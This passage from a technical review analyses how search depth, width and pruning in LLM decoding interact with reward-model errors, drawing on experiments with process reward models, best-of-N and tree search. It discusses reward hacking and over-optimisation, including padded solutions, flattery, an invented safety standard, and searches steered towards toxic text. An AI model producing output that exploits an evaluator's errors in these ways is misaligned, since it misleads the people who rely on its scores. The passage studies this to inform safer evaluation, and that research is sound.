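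Kwa and colleagues suggest a bounded reward as one way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart. This works against the KL problem, but it may not help a search that takes the maximum. Mapping every score into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order leaves the same response ranked first. Gui and colleagues' results depend only on the order of the scores, so they apply unchanged to the bounded reward. With average backup, the mapping would help, because one very large score could no longer outweigh all the others. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) defines the tail of a bounded reward by how many responses score close to the maximum, so "heavy" there means that top scores are common.

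Current reward models may not have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that the reward model Starling 7B gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model, and found them roughly normal. Its scores for random tokens were harder to classify. They also used an optimiser to look for token sequences with extreme scores. The highest-scoring sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but it was extremely improbable under the base model. Producing it 1% of the time would add 13.35 units of KL divergence but raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

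These tests measured the rewards, and Kwa and colleagues infer from the results that the errors are light-tailed too. In their theorems, light tails are safe because errors are assumed to be independent of quality, but they concede that this is probably not true in practice.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 real reward models against known answers on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing short programs, the top-scoring eighth of responses were right less often than average. For three of these models, including a Starling model of the same size as the one Kwa and colleagues tested, choosing the highest-scoring program from a pool of any size was worse than choosing one at random. The Starling model lost 16.5 percentage points. Since even small pools did worse than a random choice, rare extreme errors are an unlikely cause. Wrong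 programs must more often have some feature that raises their scores.

### Errors shared across a branch

An evaluator may consistently overrate a feature such as length or flattery. Responses with the same opening tend to share such features, so they also share the error. This does no harm if every opening has the feature equally, but if only one has it, generating more endings won't reveal the error. For example, if each ending's score contains one error shared by every ending of that opening and one independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 16 endings has an error with a standard deviation of 1.03 points. It would be 0.35 points if both errors were independent for each ending.

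In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) bound the evaluator's combined error across partial solutions in a beam search guided by a process reward model. They assume that the evaluator makes similar errors on partial solutions that it represents similarly. If its error on one partial solution is at most B, its combined error on four unrelated ones is at most 2B, but on four nearly identical ones it can reach 4B. A search that fills its beam with variations on one promising idea therefore has little protection if the evaluator is wrong about that idea.

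When the endings in a branch share part of their error, the maximisation bias within that branch is smaller, because only the independent part differs between endings. If half of the error variance is shared, the bias falls by 29%. The shared half raises or lowers the score of every ending in the branch by the same amount, however deep the search goes.

Error grows with the length of the response when a search can keep adding a feature that the score overvalues. Suppose each flattering sentence raises the score by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.5. If the search adds one at every step, the score will overstate the true reward by 10 points after ten steps and by 20 after twenty. Random errors would grow only with the square root of the number of steps. But greedy guidance would add the same sentences, because each one raises the score immediately, so the harm in this case comes from the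 length of the response rather than from lookahead.

Lookahead does more harm than greedy guidance when the overrated feature appears late in a response. In the rope tree, that feature is the invented safety standard, which greedy guidance never reaches. If every ending of B cited that standard and got the same false score of 9, average backup would choose B too.

The effect of depth also depends on what the deeper search is compared with:

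| Error structure | Effect of greater depth | What the harm is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent Gaussian errors, candidates from one source | The winner's score is increasingly too high, but its true quality rises | No harm compared with a smaller pool |
| The same errors, with one right answer in a growing pool | The right answer wins less often | A smaller pool that also contains the right answer |
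| Pass/fail scores with false passes, maximum backup | The first choice approaches chance | The first choice of a shallower search |
| Larger errors on unfamiliar or bad text | Overrated options gain an advantage that grows with depth unless discounting or exact rewards offset it | The original agent in Atari; in large pools, even a random choice |
| Heavy-tailed, independent errors | True quality rises, then returns to the base model's average | The best smaller pool |
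| Errors shared across a branch | More endings don't remove the error, and it grows if the feature accumulates | A shallower search, if the feature appears late; otherwise greedy guidance does the same harm |

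## What experiments on reasoning models show

Mathematics problems have known answers, so a program can check the result of a search without using another model as a judge. The check accepts correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, but a high score from a reward model is not enough to pass it. Most experiments on such problems varied the width of the search or the number of pruning rounds, and only a few varied lookahead depth.

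### Direct tests of lookahead depth

In 2024 Snell and colleagues compared lookahead of zero, one and three steps on 500 problems from MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems, using Google's PaLM 2-S* as the base model. On equal generation budgets, lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods. They suggest this is because generating the extra steps leaves budget for fewer candidates, and because a stronger search exploits more of the process reward model's mistakes. As evidence of this exploitation, they show solutions padded with repetitive steps and others only one or two steps long.

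Those solutions are signs of reward hacking, but any search against a PRM could produce them, so the result can't distinguish between the two reasons. Snell and colleagues' PRM was also already a value function, so lookahead had less to add than it might with another evaluator.

The result discouraged further tests of lookahead. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) cites Snell and colleagues for the view that lookahead search is inefficient, and instead compares best-of-N, beam search and a more diverse form of tree search.

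Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used the opposite design, fixing the number of candidates and letting computation grow. They ran beam search guided by a value function, with 64 candidates and 8 survivors per step. They then had the model finish each candidate once, scored the finished solution with the same value function, and combined this score with the original one. They counted a selection as successful if at least one survivor could still lead to the right answer. The table shows the change in the selection success rate, in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the base model.

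| Weight on the finished solution's score | GSM8K (school word problems) | MATH | MATH level 4, not in training | MATH level 5, not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +1.3 | −0.8 | +2.1 | +1.8 |
| 75% | +1.4 | −0.3 | +3.0 | +2.2 |
| 100% | +1.8 | +1.7 | +6.0 | +2.5 |

Looking ahead to the end of the solution helped most when the search ignored the partial score. This is the most direct evidence that lookahead can correct an evaluator, because the candidates and the evaluator stayed the same. But the gains are small, and they concern which partial solutions the search keeps, not how many problems it solves.

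Yu and colleagues got a larger improvement from a change that took less compute. They chose the survivors at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. Successful selections rose by up to 6.1 points on MATH and by more than 11 points on the two unfamiliar levels. Some of the best results came from a setting in which the scores had almost no effect. The measure favours variety, because a selection counts as successful if just one of the eight survivors is good, but by this standard the value function's top eight were clearly a poor choice.

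Other lookahead methods use the base model's own probabilities as the evaluator. *MAXS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) samples four continuations of each step, up to four steps long, and favours steps whose continuations have high, steady probabilities under the model. The continuations can run code and look up information. Removing the lookahead lowered average accuracy on five benchmarks from 63.5% to 58.5% with one base model and from 42.9% to 33.4% with another, but the versions with lookahead used 4.0 and 2.3 times as many tokens, respectively. When Zhang and colleagues varied the depth, accuracy rose between three and four steps and then stayed between 85.3% and 85.8%, with no visible decline. Going from four steps to six increased token use by half.

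*φ-Decoding* (2025), an earlier method of the same kind, reports that simulating future steps improves performance by 2.98% to 6.09%, again with extra computation. Neither method searches against a learned reward model, so their results don't show whether deeper lookahead increases reward hacking.

In *LEAD* (2026), the effect of lookahead depends on how hard the step is. Models worked on a checkers puzzle in which every move has a checkable answer, either predicting one move or planning eight moves ahead. Planning ahead raised accuracy on the hardest moves for both o4-mini and GPT-5.2, but it may have slightly lowered o4-mini's average accuracy because it introduced mistakes on easy moves. o4-mini's predictions generally became less accurate further ahead, so the harm here came from the lookahead text itself rather than a reward model's errors.

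*Planner-Guided Recursive Exploration for Diffusion Language Model Decoding* (2026) tested lookahead on a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out text over several passes. It extended a one-step search to two steps and ranked candidates by their total score over both. At comparable budgets, the two-step search was consistently less accurate on 500 MATH problems, in line with Snell and colleagues' findings.

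Lookahead performed worse in both experiments that gave every method the same amount of computation. It mostly helped in experiments that allowed it to use more. This pattern suggests that the extra computation lookahead requires explains much of its poor performance, though it does not rule out reward hacking.

*Fixing the Broken Compass* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) varied the shape of the MCTS tree and got the best accuracy with five options per node and a maximum depth of three or five. Wider and deeper trees did worse. Depth here is the number of intermediate states between the question and the end of a path, so a deeper tree divides a solution into more choices, much like a search with extra pruning rounds. The harm from depth therefore looks more like the effect of extra decisions than of looking further before choosing.

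### Scores at different points in a solution

If the evaluator is unreliable when a search makes its choices, the number of choices matters. Cinquin and colleagues tested this on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and the process reward model made for it. They compared search methods that prune at different points, but did not vary lookahead depth. They also did not match computation, and the tree searches generated considerably more tokens than best-of-8.

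| Method | Average accuracy | p-value for the difference from best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, by the PRM's last score | 72.7% | |
| Beam search with four survivors, by cumulative score | 71.9% | 0.189 |
| Greedy guidance, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 0.043 |
| Majority vote among 8 solutions | 71.4% | 0.010 |
| Greedy guidance, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 0.039 |
| MCTS | 71.2% | 0.987 |
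| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | Below 0.001 |

Beam search and MCTS used more computation than best-of-8 but did not beat it, although neither was significantly worse. The p-values come from a rank-based test, so MCTS can have a lower average than beam search but a higher p-value. MCTS had an average rank of 3.26 across the problem sets, close to 3.13 for best-of-8.

Greedy best-first search always extends the partial solution with the highest score anywhere in the tree and stops at the first finished solution it reaches. It therefore compares partial solutions of different lengths but never compares finished ones. Its result is stronger evidence about this use of a PRM than about tree search in general.

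At least one of the eight sampled solutions had the right answer 79.8% of the time, about 7 percentage points more often than the PRM picked a right one, even though it was scoring complete solutions. It was less reliable on partial ones. The correlation between its scores and correctness was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Correlations were higher on GSM8K and MATH, which the PRM's training had covered, than on the other problem sets, but about 30 steps from the end they were similarly low for both groups.

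Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM is poor at judging how early steps contribute to the outcome. Some of the decline would occur even with a perfect value function, because early steps leave the outcome open. Suppose that, ten steps from the end, half of the partial solutions have a 20% chance of success and half have an 80% chance. A value function that predicted these chances exactly would still have a correlation of only 0.6 with correctness. In that case, the PRM's correlation of 0.37 would be about 60% of the maximum possible.

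Early scores are weaker than later ones, which is a reason to look ahead to the end of the text before judging it, rather than prune early. But a single ending may be unrepresentative. The next table gives estimates of how well each kind of score would correlate with the true chance of success ten steps from the end. The estimates use the PRM's measured correlations and assume that errors on different endings are independent.

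| True chances of success | Early score | One ending | Average of 4 endings | Average of 16 endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or 80% | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

If the outcome is still fairly open, one ending is a worse guide than the early score, and lookahead helps only when the search samples several endings. If the steps so far have mostly settled the outcome, even one ending is slightly better than the early score. Snell and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both used one rollout per candidate, so we would expect small or inconsistent effects based on this calculation.

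The methods' ranking also fits this account. MCTS used the PRM only on finished solutions and had the best average rank of the tree searches. Greedy guidance used it to make an irreversible choice at every step and did significantly worse than best-of-8, though only by about a point. Increasing the candidates per step from 6 to 20 did not help. The tree searches also returned solutions with fewer steps than best-of-8 did, a milder form of the shortening that Snell and colleagues saw.

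### Pruning mistakes over many steps

A small chance of error at each pruning round can add up to a large chance of error over a long solution. Joo and Klabjan prove a version of this for PRM-guided search. They call a partial solution viable if at least one continuation leads to the right answer. At each step, greedy guidance samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The step fails if that candidate is not viable.

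This can happen in two ways. The base model may write no viable candidate, which has probability (1 − p)^N if each candidate is viable with probability p. Or it may write some, and a non-viable one gets the highest score. Suppose that k candidates are viable, and that the PRM's random errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For any cutoff λ, the probability of a wrong choice is then at least

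Φ(λ/σ)^k × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^(N − k)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any non-viable one before random error. The first factor is the chance that the errors on all the viable candidates stay below the cutoff. The second is the chance that at least one other candidate has an error large enough to overtake them. With one viable candidate out of eight and Γ = 2σ, the best choice of λ gives a minimum of about 12%. If the other seven are equally bad, the actual probability is about 29%, so the bound can be far below the true risk.

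Joo and Klabjan then multiply over steps. If every step fails with probability at least δ, the chance that the solution is still viable after T steps is at most (1 − δ)^T. For 20 steps, this gives:

| Chance of failure per step | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still viable after 20 steps, at most | 82% | 67% | 36% | 12% |

Unguided sampling also loses viable solutions at every step, so these figures alone don't show that search is worse. Unguided sampling is the N = 1 case of the same theorem, with only one candidate and a failure probability of 1 − p at each step. If p is 90%, a single unguided solution stays viable for 20 steps 12% of the time, the same as guided search with a 10% failure rate per step. Pruning therefore does worse than unguided sampling only if it keeps a viable candidate less often than a random pick would.

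Best-of-N is harder for greedy guidance to beat. Generating eight complete solutions takes about as much text as greedy guidance with eight candidates per step. At p = 90%, at least one of the eight solutions is right 65% of the time, and the evaluator then has to choose correctly only once. Greedy guidance has to fail in fewer than about 2.2% of steps to reach the same 65%. The theorem alone doesn't determine which method does better, because that depends on how accurately the evaluator judges partial solutions.

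The theorem's irreversible failures are also less common with models that revise their own work, because a partial solution that contains a mistake is still viable if the model can notice and correct it. Keeping several candidates in the beam helps too, because the search fails only when all of them are non-viable.

Yu and colleagues measured how often pruning removes the right answer. They compared beam search with repeated sampling by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right. Both methods produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search generated several times as much text because at every step it sampled eight candidates for each partial solution it had kept. The table shows beam search's lead in coverage on MATH, in percentage points, when a value function guides DeepSeekMath 7B.

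| Finished solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |

With 32 solutions, beam search lost at every level despite its extra computation, and it lost most on the hardest problems. Between 77% and 89% of its failures, depending on the model and problem set, happened because it discarded a viable partial solution it had written. On MATH, Yu and colleagues counted a partial solution as viable if at least one of 16 attempts to finish it reached the right answer. A partial solution with only a 5% chance of success per attempt passes this test 56% of the time, so some of the discarded "viable" solutions were unlikely to succeed.

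Measuring coverage also puts search at a disadvantage, because independent solutions are more varied than those that survive a single beam search, and repeated sampling gets credit for a correct answer even if no evaluator could identify it. The results show how much pruning reduces variety, which matters most when a reliable checker will examine all the finished solutions. They do not show that a user who receives one answer would be better off with repeated sampling.

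This difference in measurement helps reconcile the study's results with those of Snell and colleagues, who scored the single answer that each method selected. They divided problems into five difficulty levels by how often the base model solved them. Beam search consistently beat best-of-N at levels 3 and 4, where right answers are harder to sample. At levels 1 and 2, beam search's accuracy fell as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-N's did not. At level 5, no method helped much. Yu and colleagues likewise found the largest gains on problems of medium difficulty when they allowed only one finished solution.

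### Wider beams with good and bad evaluators

The accuracy of the evaluator also determines whether extra width helps. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* claims that each evaluator has a largest useful pool of candidates, and tests this on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. The experiments used beam widths from 1 to 4 and no lookahead. A beam of width k generated k² candidates per step, so computation grew steeply with width, from a single sample at width 1 to a comparison of 16 candidates at width 4.

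One evaluator was a PRM. The other was perplexity, which measures how improbable the base model finds a text, and the search favoured text with low perplexity. These are the changes in accuracy from width 1 to width 4:

| Base model | Guided by perplexity | Guided by the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | About 0 | +3.4 points, from 71.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.4 points | +6.2 points, from 59.2% to 65.4% |
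| Mistral-7B | −3.9 points | +8.9 points, from 42.3% to 51.2% |

The same search algorithm helped with the PRM but had no effect or did harm with perplexity. The evidence for the gains is stronger than the evidence for the harm. With Llama and perplexity, the standard error was 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so the loss of 5.4 points is only about one and a half standard errors. All three models did best with the PRM at the widest beam tested, so the experiment did not confirm the theory's more important prediction, that even a good evaluator starts to do harm when the search is wide enough.

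Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, provide further evidence that probability is a poor guide for beam search. They tested eight open models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on problems from a mathematics competition and graduate-level science questions, again varying beam width and letting computation grow. As beams widened, accuracy fell for the models without special training in reasoning, and it fell sharply beyond a width of two for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. It stayed flat or declined for models that are stronger at long reasoning, such as GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B.

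These results seem to conflict with *MAXS*, which also relies on the base model's probabilities but gains from lookahead. However, *MAXS* samples the next step in proportion to a combined score instead of always keeping the highest, and that score rewards steadiness across the continuation as well as an increase in probability. This gives the search fewer chances to pick text that is merely fluent. Some of the continuations also contain the output of working code, which adds some facts that the original partial text lacked.

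### When guided search beats best-of-N

Guided search has clear successes too. Li and colleagues used one PRM with two base models and got opposite results on MATH:

| Base model and problem set | Best-of-N | MCTS | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 87% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 61% | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OlympiadBench | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K | 95% | 95% | 94% |
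| Llama3.1-8B, MATH | 62% | 57% | 56% |
| Llama3.1-8B, OlympiadBench | 23% | 19% | 15% |

These accuracies are not adjusted for the number of tokens each method generated, but a difference in computation would not easily explain why search gained 10 to 12 points on MATH with Qwen and lost 5 to 6 with Llama. One possible explanation is that the PRM is itself built on a Qwen model, so it may be better at scoring Qwen's partial solutions. With Llama, best-of-N using the PRM's scores still beat a majority vote by 5 points on MATH, so the PRM was useful for scoring finished solutions there, though it may not have been for partial ones.

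Snell and colleagues also had trouble with a PRM that was unfamiliar with the model it scored. They first trained it on a public set of GPT-4 solution steps labelled by humans, and even best-of-N could easily exploit it when PaLM 2 wrote the solutions. They then trained a new PRM on PaLM 2 rollouts for their search experiments. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, the PRM is built on a Mistral model, and Mistral gained most from search. The paper attributes this to Mistral having the lowest initial accuracy, but the PRM's familiarity with Mistral could also explain it, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

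Li and colleagues found that choosing answers with a reward model gave worse results than a majority vote on easy problems and better results on hard ones, with both best-of-N and MCTS. On an easy problem most samples are already right, so a vote rarely fails, but a reward model can still pick an unusual wrong answer. The wrong answers that scored highest were usually rare, often appearing fewer than five times among the samples. As the number of samples grew, the reward model also switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. Li and colleagues suggest that rare answers are unlike the reward model's training data. Reward models make larger errors on such unfamiliar text, and wider searches are more likely to encounter it.

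*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* concludes that the best search method depends on the base model, the PRM and the difficulty of the problem. With a method chosen to suit these conditions, a 3-billion-parameter model outperformed a 405-billion-parameter one. In *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026), PRM-guided search brought a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to about the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter one on three sets of mathematics problems. Both results strongly support spending computation on search, but a comparison with a larger model does not show that guidance at every step is better than sampling complete solutions and scoring them once.

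The size of a reported gain also depends on the baseline. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues report that MCTS methods routinely gain 10% to 40% over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, but greedy decoding produces only one solution. In the experiments for *MAXS*, MCTS did worse than a single chain of reasoning with one base model, scoring 48.8% against 52.9%, although it used about 3,700 times as many tokens. However, *MAXS* proposes a rival method, and the MCTS it tested pruned by the model's own judgement or by rollouts, without a trained PRM. Wei and colleagues argue that tree search works best where a program can reliably check finished answers, and they call for a standard way to report computation.

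Some search methods are easier to compare fairly with best-of-N. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) divides a budget of N among N/w partial solutions and samples w new blocks of text from each, so every round generates N blocks, as best-of-N would. The search differs from best-of-N only in how often it prunes. Its value function is trained on the outcomes of completed solutions, which suits it to judging partial ones.

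*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that, in theory, beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-N when the search estimates token probabilities from sampled continuations and uses a reward model only on complete responses. This avoids the weak early scores that Cinquin and colleagues measured, but it depends on probability being a good guide, and experiments by Agarwal and colleagues give reason to doubt that it is.

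*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) compares its search method with best-of-N using exactly the same amount of computation. The method samples continuations of several partial texts, uses the highest scores to estimate how well the best continuation of each could score, and spends the rest of its budget on the most promising texts. It consistently earned higher rewards than best-of-N across several base models and reward models. However, the paper measured reward, not the share of right answers. This search would earn more proxy reward whether the highest scores came from correct solutions or from the reward model's largest mistakes.

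## What experiments on preference and safety rewards show

No calculation can check whether advice about an old climbing rope is helpful, harmless and honest. A reward model for such text learns from people's preferences, and its mistakes are more likely to be systematic. If the people who compared the training responses usually favoured long or confident ones, the model will overrate length and confidence everywhere. Step-by-step scoring may also suit such text less well. In their 2025 survey, Wei and colleagues cite research showing that step-level reward models respond more to mathematical logic than to the coherence of ordinary language. The results from mathematics may therefore not carry over.

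### Measuring over-optimisation without an answer key

In the standard method, a large "gold" reward model replaces human judges and labels pairs of responses. Researchers train a smaller proxy on those labels, search for responses with high proxy scores, and score the results with the gold model. They then repeat this with a stronger search. Over-optimisation has occurred if the gold score falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

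Unlike human judges, a gold model can score millions of responses, but it detects only the errors that the proxy adds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* notes that people's labels can differ from what they want, and that its method does not measure this difference. Two reward models can also share a mistake. If the gold model also treated the invented safety standard in the rope tree as real, it would give B2y a high score, and the experiment would count the reward hacking as a success.

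Some researchers instead ask a strong language model such as GPT-4 which of two responses is better. This avoids the need for a gold reward model, but GPT-4 has its own biases, including a preference for longer answers.

### Best-of-N with preference rewards

Most measurements of over-optimisation use best-of-N, which *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* describes as beam search with depth 1 and width N. Increasing N therefore changes only the width of the search.

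The experiments that established the method, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, used a gold model with 6 billion parameters and proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion. As N grew, gold reward rose and then fell, following the formula

gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. Gao and colleagues chose this formula for the reward using results up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted results up to N = 60,000.

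According to the formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so the decline is very slow. If the peak is at N = 100, the gain over the base model develops like this:

| N | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 | 5.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the peak gain | 0% | 86% | 100% | 92% | 56% | 0% |

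Best-of-N search can therefore use an N far above the best value and still do much better than no search. Gao and colleagues also show that independent, normally distributed errors would not produce any decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data, where a feature such as length no longer indicates quality.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once as N grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

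They state this for any bounded true reward, but it needs a further condition. Suppose that a response is good if the proxy ranks it in the top 1% or between the 40th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good response this often:

| N | 1 | 3 | 25 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good response returned | 51% | 69% | 29% | 92% |

Here the true reward rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking, for example if it improves up to some score and then gets worse. Without that condition, an experiment that stops at the first decline may miss a later recovery, and one that finds no decline may have stopped too early to see one.

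Khalaf and colleagues first ran a synthetic test in which the proxy agreed with the true reward except among its highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship, so the eventual fall in true reward was built in. Their second test is better evidence. They trained proxies with 44 million parameters on up to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, a reward model based on human preferences, and used them to choose among as many as 12,600 responses per prompt. With some of these proxies, true reward also rose and then fell. However, the proxies are tiny by current standards, and in the runs that Khalaf and colleagues highlight, a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong.

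Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a limit on how far best-of-N can fall short of an ideal way of responding. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

C/N + ε√N

where C measures how rarely the base model writes the ideal responses and ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the base model's output. The first term shrinks as N grows, because the sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second grows, because the sample is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The N that makes the total smallest is proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3).

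With four options per step, each extra level of a full tree multiplies the number of leaves by four, but the best N grows fourfold only if ε falls to an eighth of its previous value. This scaling comes from a worst-case guarantee for best-of-N, and a real tree search may do better, but it suggests that modest improvements in the evaluator do not justify much more search.

The main experiments by Huang and colleagues used questions with known answers. With Phi-3-Mini as the base model and N = 8,192, accuracy on school word problems was 5.6% lower than the base model's when using the smallest of four reward models, and 13.1% higher when using the largest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that accuracy on these problems rose and then fell as search increased with several reward models. The same amount of search can therefore help or harm depending on the reward model, even when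 the correct answers are known.

The newest large experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returns to preferences and studies how much search a given amount of preference data can support. It trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward each proxy reached grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. For the smallest proxies, this fit was hardly better than one using ln M (R² of 0.992 against 0.990), so the slow growth is more certain than its exact form.

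Under the paper's theory, the KL divergence should also grow no faster than the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For best-of-N, this allows N to grow in proportion to M. Guided decoding reaches the limit much faster. Under Mudgal and colleagues' bound, each extra round of best-of-four can add 0.64 to the KL divergence, which would call for 1.9 times as many comparisons. Ten extra rounds would call for about 580 times as many.

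### Guided decoding with repeated choices

The same bound shows why best-of-N results are hard to apply to guided decoding. Sixteen rounds of best-of-four generate only as much text as four complete responses, but they can move as far from the base model as best-of-70,000, slightly beyond the largest N that Gao and colleagues tested.

That does not mean they do as much damage. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the proxy's scores, needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N both to raise gold reward and to over-optimise. They warn against using KL divergence to compare methods. The relationship between proxy and gold scores differed less between the two methods, so the proxy score may be better for matching the strength of different searches.

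Guided decoding can improve text by measures other than the proxy reward. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated text from ARGS above text from greedy decoding. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) found a similar benefit when a language model served as its own evaluator.

Their model learned by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The reward is instead implicit in the probabilities. For each token, it is

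β × ln(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

where β is a constant that controls how far training may move the model. Rafailov and colleagues consider a search that adds up the rewards of several tokens, includes a penalty for drift, and adds an exact value function's estimate for the text that follows. Each token's contribution can be rewritten as its log-probability under the trained model plus the difference between the values before and after it. When the search adds these up, the intermediate values cancel. Only the log-probabilities and the value of the starting text remain, and the starting text is the same for every candidate. Ordinary beam search for probable text is therefore a form of reward-guided search if the model comes from DPO.

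They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared its summaries of 256 posts with the ones people had preferred. Keeping five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10–15%, which they describe as comparable to the gains Mudgal and colleagues reported for search guided by a value function. With even more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. This decline is probably real, because GPT-4's preference for long answers should have hidden some of it, but a win rate based on 256 posts has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

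Rafailov and colleagues write that reward hacking may be a problem with "deeper search", but they varied the search's width, meaning the number of beams. At every width, the search pruned its candidates at each token, so longer summaries involved more pruning rounds. Once the summaries began to grow, the number of rounds increased along with the width.

Length is a known bias that designers can try to correct. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO and similar training methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4. The correction changed how the win rate depended on KL divergence, but it did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. This result comes from training, which changes the model's weights. If it also applies to decoding, correcting for length would not be enough to make a wider or deeper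 search safe.

### Theorems about the reported reward

If a best-of-N search adds new responses to its old sample, the highest score cannot fall. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) states a similar theorem for a tree search called TREASURE. The search guides a diffusion model that starts with every token hidden, and it branches on the next token to reveal. To score an unfinished text, it fills every remaining gap with the model's most probable token and scores the result, which is a rough form of lookahead to the end of the text.

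According to the theorem, keeping more texts after each step never lowers the reward of the returned text. But this requires the wide search to keep every text the narrow one keeps, and pruning doesn't guarantee that. On the rope tree, a search that keeps one text per step returns A1y, with a score of 7. Suppose B1 and B2 each scored 8, but their best ending scored 4. A search that keeps two texts would then replace A1 and A2 with B1 and B2, and return a response that scores 4. Wider searches may still get higher rewards on average, and in TREASURE's experiments they did.

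An exact value function doesn't remove this difficulty either. Rohatgi and colleagues construct cases in which greedy decoding and beam search still miss the highest-reward response. The values in these cases come from the rule between average and maximum backup, and the problem disappears as that rule approaches the maximum.

A theorem of this kind can be true without implying anything about true reward. On the original rope tree, scoring all eight endings raises the reported reward but lowers the true one. Ruling this out would require an assumption about the evaluator's errors, and TREASURE's theorem has none. TREASURE's other guarantees compare the score of a filled-in text with the average score of possible completions, but both scores come from the same reward function.

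The experiments have the same limitation. Classifiers for grammar, sentiment and toxicity guided the search and also supplied the reported results, although the researchers measured the diversity of the text as well. These results, on a scale up to 100, are for 128-token continuations of 15 prompts:

| Method | Language-model evaluations per step | Positive sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
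| No search | 1 | 12.4 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 65.6 | 11.1 |
| TREASURE | 2 | 98.7 | 64.0 |
| TREASURE | 8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The researchers deliberately raised toxicity to test control. The result also shows that a search can steer a model towards harmful text as effectively as away from it.

Comparing methods by the number of language-model evaluations favours the tree search, because that count leaves out classifier scoring. Best-of-16 uses 16 classifier scores per returned text, while TREASURE, with two texts kept per step and five options for each, uses about 1,275. TREASURE therefore has many more chances to find text that the classifier overrates, and a perfect score of 100 can't show how often that happened. A second classifier, trained on different data and not used in the search, would at least provide a separate check on whether the text was positive or toxic.

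### How much of this evidence concerns depth

None of these comparisons separates lookahead depth from other changes in the search:

| Experiment | What changed | Lookahead | Measure besides the guiding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, Gao and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues | Number of responses | Always to the end | Gold reward model |
| ARGS | Guidance compared with greedy decoding | None | GPT-4 comparisons |
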